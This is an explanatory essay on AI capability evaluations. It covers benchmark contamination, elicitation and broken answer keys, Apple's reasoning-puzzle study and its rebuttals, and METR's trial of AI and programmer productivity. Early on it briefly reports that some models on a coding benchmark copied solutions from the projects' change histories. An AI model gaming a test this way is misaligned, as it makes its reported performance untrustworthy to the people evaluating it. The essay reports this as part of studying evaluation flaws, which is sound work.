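# How Skeptical and Bullish Findings About AI Capabilities Get Overturned

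## From a test score to a claim about capability

A capability evaluation is any test, trial or study that people use to support a claim about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or computer code. Some are agents, language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic or agreed way of scoring the answers. Other evaluations are trials with human participants. Many of these measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what others achieve without it.

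Companies and governments act on the results. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses them in its decisions about safety and release, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Yet the methods are young. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put out draft guidance on benchmark testing only in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Later scrutiny has undone skeptical findings, which indicate less capability than people generally believed, as well as bullish findings, which indicate more. (Both words describe findings. The people who publish them may hold any view at all.)

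### The chain from tasks to forecasts

Nobody observes a capability directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a well-known benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right number. Evaluators choose tasks, have a system attempt them and mark the attempts. They or their readers then turn the score into a claim about an ability, and sometimes turn that claim into a forecast about later systems.

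First, a system should be able to solve a test's tasks if, and only if, it has the ability in question. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, fails this condition. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

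The tasks should also be new to the system. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65 percent of published physics questions correctly but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. Leakage occurs when the answer reaches the model or the grader during the test. On one coding benchmark, some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

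Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and the token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model can read and write. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that these choices can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

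How much elicitation is enough depends on the claim. Ordinary prompts are enough to support a claim about what office workers get from a chatbot. To support a claim that a model cannot help a determined attacker, evaluators have to try about as hard as the attacker would to get that help from the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there is no clear point at which they have tried hard enough.

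A benchmark marks each response against an answer key, which is a set of reference answers or tests. The result should show whether the system did the task. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in seven that could make the result wrong. Seven of the ten also had flaws in the tasks themselves.

Even a correct score describes only the tasks in the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for extending the score to other tasks of the same kind: the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one population of tasks, and there are enough of them. The number of items also affects statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose one model can solve 60 percent of some kind of task and another 65 percent, and each attempts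 a separate set of 100. The difference between their scores would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about one time in nine, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the models are equal. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Inferring ability from a score also depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of exam problems written for students without calculators. These problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fodor goes further, arguing that a machine may use a shallower method to solve a problem that requires deep insight from a human. This is a sound objection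 to inferring ability directly from a score, but Fodor also concludes that language models lack robust reasoning, and the evidence for that stronger conclusion comes from models up to early 2025.

Claims about practical use require a further inference, often one that connects studies by different people. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that combining two well-supported inferences does not always produce a third that is well supported. A benchmark may show that a model answers legal questions well when the relevant text comes with the question. A law firm may separately show that its lawyers produce good memos with an AI research tool. Both studies can be right without the first supporting the second, because the tasks, the software and the people differ. Vendors of legal research tools once advertised them as free of invented content because of how they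 had built them. A later evaluation found such content in answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

Forecasts need all of this and also some stability over time. If the trend in scores depends on how evaluators ran the tests, such as how many tokens they allowed per task, the forecast will too. For example, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. For the same models, all from the past year, the fitted trend is about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

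### Why success and failure differ as evidence

A valid success shows that a system can do the task in the tested setup, but a failure doesn't rule out success in a different setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common type of software flaw in 5 percent of cases. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded in 71 percent of cases on a single attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

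Larger token budgets can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On several benchmarks, including some in mathematics and programming, scores kept rising well past the point where published evaluations normally stop. In one of the study's two conditions, the models were told after each submission whether the answer was correct, which seldom happens in real work. But larger budgets and repeated submissions also helped in the condition without that feedback.

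Despite this asymmetry, a failure can be evidence of inability, and the evidence is stronger after a serious and varied effort than after one short prompt. It is also stronger if the score had stopped rising before the test ended. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual token budget, so spending more tokens in the same way would probably not have helped, though another method might have. Careful evaluators therefore report the setup along with the failure.

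A success is also limited evidence. One valid pass in a hundred attempts shows that a system can do something, but does not settle whether anyone could rely on it. A pass isn't valid if it comes from a leaked answer or a lax test.

### How errors mix in a score

Flaws in a benchmark do not all push a score the same way, and a little algebra shows how they combine. Take a benchmark of *N* tasks and let *b* be the share that is broken. A task counts as broken if the mark no longer tracks whether the system did the work, for example because the key is wrong, because the tests demand a detail that the instructions omit, or because incomplete work can pass. Let *a* be the system's accuracy on the sound tasks and *f* its pass rate on the broken ones. The sound tasks then yield (1 − *b*)*N* × *a* passes, and the broken tasks yield *bN* × *f*. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the score:

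*S* = (1 − *b*)*a* + *bf*

Suppose that 30 percent of the tasks are broken (*b* = 0.3), about the share that OpenAI estimated for one widely used coding benchmark. Suppose also that the system solves 90 percent of the sound tasks (*a* = 0.9) and that the broken ones are impossible to pass (*f* = 0). The score is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so a system with 90 percent accuracy appears to have 63 percent. Of the 37 points it loses, 30 come from broken tasks and only 7 from real mistakes. Similarly, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the older benchmarks cleaned for the study, most of the apparent model errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

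Suppose the training data contained the published solutions. A model that has memorized the solution to a task can then pass even if the tests require a detail the task doesn't state. If this happens on half of the broken tasks, *f* = 0.5 and the score becomes 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Contamination has partly offset the effect of the faulty tests, moving the score closer to the true 90 percent.

Subtracting *a* from both sides of the formula makes the pattern plain:

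*S* − *a* = *b*(*f* − *a*)

The score is too low when the system does worse on broken tasks than on sound ones, and too high when it does better. If its success rates on both are equal, the score is correct, however many tasks are broken. Comparisons between models can also be wrong for this reason. Two equally capable models would score 15 points apart on this benchmark if *f* were 0 for one and 0.5 for the other.

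Correcting a score therefore requires estimating *f* as well as finding the broken tasks. A score of 63 percent with 30 percent of tasks broken implies an accuracy of 90 percent if *f* is zero, but only about 69 percent if *f* is one half. The Rogan–Gladen formula of 1978 uses an equation of the same form to estimate the true share of positive cases from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to evaluations where one language model grades another's work. That correction also requires an estimate of the error rates.

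In practice *f* varies from model to model, sometimes widely. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) examined how often reward models, which rate other models' answers during training, agreed with wrong labels on test items. One reward model agreed 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Either contamination or heavy tuning to the benchmark would explain the difference.

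A model that has memorized solutions to broken tasks has probably memorized some to sound tasks as well, which the example above ignores. Suppose the model would solve 70 percent of sound tasks it had not seen, but memorization raised its accuracy on the test's sound tasks to 90 percent. The score would still be 78 percent, but it would overstate the model's ability by 8 points instead of understating it by 12. The score alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

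A more accurate score also doesn't mean a better test. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) models an evaluation as a series of stages that each keep only part of the valid signal. The retained shares multiply, so stages that keep 70, 80 and 75 percent leave 42 percent at the end. Caban presents this model as a heuristic, not a theorem. It is compatible with the cancellation above, because memorization moved the score toward the right number but made the benchmark a worse measure of ability.

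### Four fates of a finding

Sometimes the researchers who made a claim, or an institution that stands behind it, withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, urged other developers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro, then audited the benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. In other cases, a different number or conclusion replaces the first. Zhu and colleagues showed that KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write correct code for graphics chips, overstated their success by 31 percentage points because its checks missed too many errors. Withdrawals and corrections of this kind usually mean that a finding has been overturned, which is to say that the result does not support the claim because of a flaw in the method or the inference. A finding can also stay in print, uncorrected, long after critics have exposed the flaw.

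A finding is narrowed when the result holds, but for fewer systems, tasks or people than originally claimed. Many findings could be narrowed this way. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5 percent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

Finally, a result can be overtaken, meaning that it was sound at the time but newer systems have since changed the answer. The same audit suggests that this can happen easily, since the median paper tested models that were already behind the best available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in 2025. Many of the test dates behind that figure are estimates, and the gap is only about a third as large in the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model. Gringras and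 Salahshoor point out that a gap of either size does not by itself make a finding wrong.

An overtaken finding is therefore not a failure of method. Rerunning the original test on the original system would give the same result, within chance variation. When a finding is overturned, correcting the flaw changes the result even though the system is the same. Readers who confuse the two will distrust careful researchers for having published before the next model came out. They can also mistake a rise in scores after a faulty answer key is fixed for progress in AI, when no system has improved. Old findings are harder to sort because only 18.4 percent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined give the date of the test.

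The following cases date from 2023 to 2026 and range from a puzzle study at Apple to trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. They are prominent, and critics or the original researchers have documented them well enough for an outsider to trace what went wrong. They do not show how often evaluations fail, because surprising claims attract scrutiny, while a dull result with the same flaw may never be checked. The review by Bean and colleagues is closer to a fair sample because it systematically searched the proceedings of six leading conferences. However, it counts weak practices rather than wrong conclusions, and a benchmark with weak practices can still give the right answer.

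## Apple's puzzle study and the claim that reasoning models collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues in June 2025, reported that reasoning models solved small puzzles well but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working, usually called thinking, before they answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, brought this skeptical finding to a wide public in his essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?* Critics soon replied that the experiments were broken, and some were, but not enough to explain the main result.

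### Four puzzles and where the models failed

The Apple team chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower on the 2025 edition, perhaps because their training data contained some of the 2024 problems. Puzzles let researchers raise the difficulty in small steps while keeping the rules the same, and a simulator can check every move.

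In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks *n* blocks in a given order.

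The team took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, with a budget of 64,000 tokens and no tools. The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. A solution failed if it contained even one illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, models did about as well or better without thinking, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones models scored zero with or without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves) but hardly ever with eight (255 moves). On River Crossing it failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent, so "collapse" means a very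 low success rate, which may not be exactly zero.

Two other results seemed hard to explain by difficulty alone. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero, although most of their token budget was still available. This pattern was strongest in o3-mini. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the team put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, even though following a method should be easier than finding one. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that the argument rested on this kind of evidence and not on the fact that the models had limits, since humans have limits too.

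### The impossible crossings

The best-known rebuttal was a comment by Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later described it as a joke filled with errors. Marcus dismissed the comment for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, but it did contain a correct argument.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the Apple team had used a three-seat boat for River Crossing with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. A boat with *k* seats can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across when *k* is two or three, so three seats are enough for at most five pairs. With four or more seats, any number of pairs can cross. The simulator had therefore marked models as failing impossible puzzles, which are broken tasks with a pass rate of zero in the scoring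 formula given earlier. Lawsen also claimed that the models had lost marks for correctly recognizing the puzzles as unsolvable, but the comment quotes no output in which a model did so.

Apple's revised paper drops the cases with six or more pairs. Apple's stated reason is that these cases need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. The team has a stronger defense of the remaining results, which is that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, well within the solvable range. Scores had already fallen to zero before the impossible cases began.

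### The token budget

Lawsen's other main objection was that models ran out of room to write the answer to Tower of Hanoi. This is a matter of arithmetic. One move takes about 10 tokens, which gives the following lengths for a complete list of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
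| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 15 disks, the list of moves is about five times as long as the budget, so failure was certain. Twelve disks is a borderline case because the list fits once but not twice, and the prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. With eight disks, where the models were already failing, the list takes up a twenty-fifth of the budget.

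The first version of the comment did not show this gap because it assumed that a model would write out the full list of moves again at every step. The tokens needed would then grow with the square of the number of moves, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers objected that models do not work this way. The comment also stated a figure of 5 tokens per move, but its formulas used 10. The second version corrected both points, raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks and conceded that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits".

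Lawsen then fell back on a different explanation, that models stop early because the answer would be long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may account for some failures on the largest towers, but it does not fit the errors that the Apple team found on smaller ones. A model that only cut its answer short would have listed correct moves until it stopped. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023.

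In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus had accepted the objection for 12 disks but rejected it for eight. The arithmetic supports Marcus on this point. The Apple team removed the towers of more than 12 disks from the revised paper and kept the conclusion.

The team also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2 percent of eight-disk towers and collapsing at nine. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, but the test does not rule out an accumulation of small mistakes, which a model can make even at temperature zero.

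A smaller objection concerned Blocks World. The prompt Lawsen quoted asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find. The prompt printed in Apple's revision asks only for "the sequence of moves". Apple did not answer this criticism separately in the revision, so it is hard to say how much the wording affected the Blocks World scores.

### Do tools count as reasoning?

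Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and notes that he ran too few trials for a statistically strong result. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's study. The test is suggestive at best, although later papers have cited it as evidence.

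It still raised the question of whether models should be allowed to use code, which better data would not have settled. The Apple team had excluded tools on purpose. They replied that they wanted to assess how a model works through a problem, and that a program for Tower of Hanoi is so well known that a model can probably reproduce it from its training data. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to find out whether they understand the method. Marcus uses the same comparison, and counts success with code as a victory for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

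Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access. For claims about practical use or misuse, it is better to test the model with its tools, because the score depends on them. Apple's result does not show how well models perform with such tools, and Apple did not design the study to show that.

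Their exam comparison also has a weakness, because writing out 255 moves by a known rule tests care more than understanding. If reproducing a familiar program is poor evidence that a model can reason, then failing to carry out the same procedure by hand is also poor evidence that it can't. The Apple team argues that a system needs reliable step-by-step execution before anyone can trust it to write complex code. Lawsen's small test suggests that a model can write correct code without executing every step reliably, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently wrote a correct program for a puzzle that it could not solve move by move.

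### Repeating the tests with the faults removed

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) reran the two most disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested, and ran 10 trials of each setting. To remove answer length as a factor, they asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

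The River Crossing results were very different. With solvable cases only, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, a solution of up to 200 moves. This is weaker evidence against Apple's claim than it may seem, because four seats make the puzzle easy. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back without breaking any rules, because every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this takes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. The model did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where far fewer sequences work. Still, the 100-pair result shows that a long answer is not in itself a barrier.

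The CSIC group's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat crossings attracted less attention but is more damaging to Apple's claim. The Apple team used two seats for three pairs, the case their defense of River Crossing relied on. Because the CSIC group tested a different model and ran only 10 trials, the result doesn't show that Apple's measurements were wrong. It does suggest that the failure was specific to particular models and not general to reasoning models.

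The replication also complicates the finding about shrinking effort. When one model worked in steps, it used fewer tokens per request on the hardest towers, as in Apple's data. When two copies took turns, token use per request stayed high even though they failed. The decline therefore depends on how the test is run, so it is weak evidence of a built-in limit.

The models might also have failed because they had to keep track of the disks themselves. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated board that displayed the position after each move and blocked illegal ones. With the board, the models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote the solution in one go, and they often got stuck in loops. In the one-go tests, no answer reached the 30,000-token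 limit. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact tower sizes at which the models failed mean little, but neither the token limit nor the need to track the disks seems to explain the failures at eight disks.

### Small mistakes over many moves

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of its earlier moves. It then completes a solution of *L* moves with probability *p* to the power *L*. At 99 percent accuracy per move, it would solve 73 percent of five-disk towers, 28 percent of seven-disk towers and 8 percent of eight-disk towers. A graph of these rates would look like a collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. The rates drop sharply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the puzzle.

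This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all of Apple's data. Marcus says Claude's accuracy with seven disks was below 80 percent. If it was close to 80, a constant error rate would predict roughly 64 percent with eight disks, far above what the team observed. Some models also made their first mistake earlier on larger towers than on smaller ones. And a model with 99 percent accuracy per move would solve an 11-move crossing about nine times out of ten.

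Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that models in Apple's study knew the plan for Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then made mistakes carrying it out. In their own experiment, they supplied the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. They searched for the longest list that each model could handle in one response with at least 80 percent accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Such a wide range among models from a single year is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the technology. Their explanation fits Tower of Hanoi better than River Crossing, where the first error came as early as the fourth move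 and there is little sign that the model had a correct plan.

If execution is the problem, better error correction should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call asked for a single move and supplied the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and counted each remaining answer as a vote. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

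The mathematics explains why so small a lead is enough. If a model chooses the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right move wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing a million moves without error is about 99.9 percent, compared with practically zero without voting.

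The system succeeded, but people had designed it around the puzzle. They had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the run is little evidence of whether a model could plan the solution by itself. It does qualify Apple's finding that an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help, because the strategy was useful once the model had to apply it to only one move at a time and the software could correct its mistakes by voting.

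Voting also has a limit, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed with Checker Jumping in *LEAD*. Most moves were easy for the models they tested, but on a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting then makes things worse. If a model picks the right move 40 percent of the time, that move wins a three-vote lead only 23 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these positions by having the model continue several moves ahead, which can expose an error, and by combining the results from neighboring positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers a side (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it worked on each move in isolation. Their paper, which carries the names of both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, attributes such failures largely to execution.

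### Newer models and what is left of the claim

The pattern appears to have persisted in some later models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50 percent, beyond a size that varied by task. They are less convincing when they propose that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop is a sign of shallow pattern matching. The formula they give for compounding errors also produces an abrupt drop in Tower of Hanoi for any system that sometimes makes mistakes.

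On a simpler kind of task, newer reasoning models hardly declined as problems grew. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could connect a chain of stated links, such as A to B and B to C. GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of only about 1 percent at a problem size of 144, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking failed once a problem required more than one link. Both studies date from spring 2026, so neither shows how the strongest models at the end of that year would do on Apple's puzzles.

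The failures on river crossings with six or more pairs, and on Tower of Hanoi puzzles too tall for the token budget, no longer count as evidence of collapse. The remaining failures are valid, but they don't establish a fundamental barrier, because they could come from unreliable execution and they varied with the model and the prompting method.

The collapse finding still holds in a narrower form. Several reasoning models from early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably solve four kinds of puzzle beyond modest sizes, and giving them the algorithm did not help on the two puzzles where the team tried it. The exact sizes at which the models failed are the part most likely to be out of date, but the 2026 tests mostly used other tasks or more elaborate scaffolds, so their results are not directly comparable.

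Marcus correctly pointed out within days that the token limit could not explain the failures at eight disks. He also concluded that models like these have only a remote chance of leading to human-level general intelligence, but a puzzle about error-free repetition could not provide the evidence for that. A more modest warning in the same essays has held up better. Marcus argued that success on a small case can mislead users about the next size up, so they have little choice but to test each one. The hard positions in Checker Jumping support this warning, because they differed from model to model and could not be predicted from a model's near-perfect record on the other moves.

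## The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

Puzzle scores are poor evidence of whether a model helps people at work. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, tested this more directly with a randomized trial of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

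### How the trial worked

The 16 participants regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

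If the coin flip allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, reported their own working time and earned $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

METR estimated the effect with this equation:

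log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, which came to 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The equation includes the forecast because the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others. Without this correction, the difference in average time would have been 34 percent.

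In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. METR also had preliminary results from AI agents working alone on several of the same projects. The agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work can pass automatic tests but still need a lot of fixing by a maintainer.

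### What randomizing by task controls for

Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so neither skill nor difficulty could systematically favor one condition. Each developer worked in both conditions, so a fast developer lowered the average time in both. Defining tasks in advance also avoids a weakness of studies that count lines of code or finished changes, which can rise with AI just because the code is wordier or people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

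Randomization can't correct for who agrees to take part or which tasks they list, and it doesn't ensure that developers treat tasks with and without AI alike after assignment. They knew when they could use AI, chose the order of their tasks, and could do more than a task strictly required. Relative to the forecast time, they wrote 47 percent more code with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If some of the extra time went into better software, the 19 percent figure overstates how much AI slowed them down. But we would then expect a larger slowdown among the developers who said that AI had led them to widen their tasks, and theirs was smaller than the rest.

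The result is also only an average. Each task was done once, with AI either allowed or not, so nobody can know how long it would have taken under the other condition. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzed METR's public data and calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3 percent of the tasks or as many as 82 percent.

### Objections to the trial itself

The trial had only sixteen participants. Lijo reproduced the 19 percent slowdown, but a method designed for few participants gave an interval from −0.2 to +41.6 percent, which just includes zero. METR had tried several other ways of calculating the uncertainty, and most gave similar results, while one gave a somewhat wider interval. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the slowdown did not come from just one or two people.

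The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Given the standard error Lijo reports, the estimated slowdown had to be about 17 percent or more to be statistically significant. If the true slowdown had been 10 percent, the trial would have detected it only about one time in five, and would have overestimated it each time it did. The true slowdown may therefore be smaller than the estimated 19 percent.

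A lack of practice, which critics could also blame, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. METR gave them a short training session and later sent occasional tips. Developers who already knew Cursor had a similar slowdown, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference.

One result supported the objection. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25 percent faster with AI. But after the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moved the estimated speedup for the most experienced group to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle the question, and Becker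 and colleagues accept that much more practice might help.

The researchers agree with the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. This familiarity helps explain the slowdown, which was larger on tasks that developers already had experience with. One developer said of a specialized part of the code that they maintained themselves, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The objection limits the people and projects the result applies to, but it doesn't make the result wrong.

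The main results used the developers' own reports of their time, so METR checked those reports against the screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25 percent and the reports 24 percent. For about 12 percent of tasks, reviewers had not finished checking the code when the trial ended, so METR estimated how much work remained. The slowdown was still 14 to 23 percent under deliberately extreme assumptions about that work. Hourly pay gave developers a reason to take their time, but that reason applied both with and without AI.

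METR could not rule out that people who relied heavily on AI had declined to join because they would have to give it up on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to take part again for that reason.

### Objections to the way people quoted it

METR had expected people to overgeneralize. The paper lists conclusions that the trial does not support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers and that future models would not help in the same setting. METR (2025) later explained that it had considered leading with the developers' overestimates, which it regarded as the more robust finding, but headlined the slowdown because it trusted the measurement. The slowdown was also partly in tension with METR's time-horizon research, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and playing it down could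 have misled readers if METR was overestimating AI.

In July 2026, when the tools in the trial were already out of date, the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网) was still reporting the figure in *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a headline that translates roughly as "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent". The headline mentions neither the age of the tools nor the kind of developer. It also gets the arithmetic wrong. Someone who takes 19 percent longer does 1/1.19, or 84 percent, as much work per hour, which is a drop of 16 percent. These faults are in the reporting and don't change the trial's findings.

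### Felt speed and measured speed

Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers' estimates after the trial implied about 80. That gap is 39 percentage points, and it would still be 20 if AI had made no difference. The finding that developers overestimated AI's benefit is therefore safer than the finding that AI slowed them down. Experts did no better, as economists had predicted a time saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

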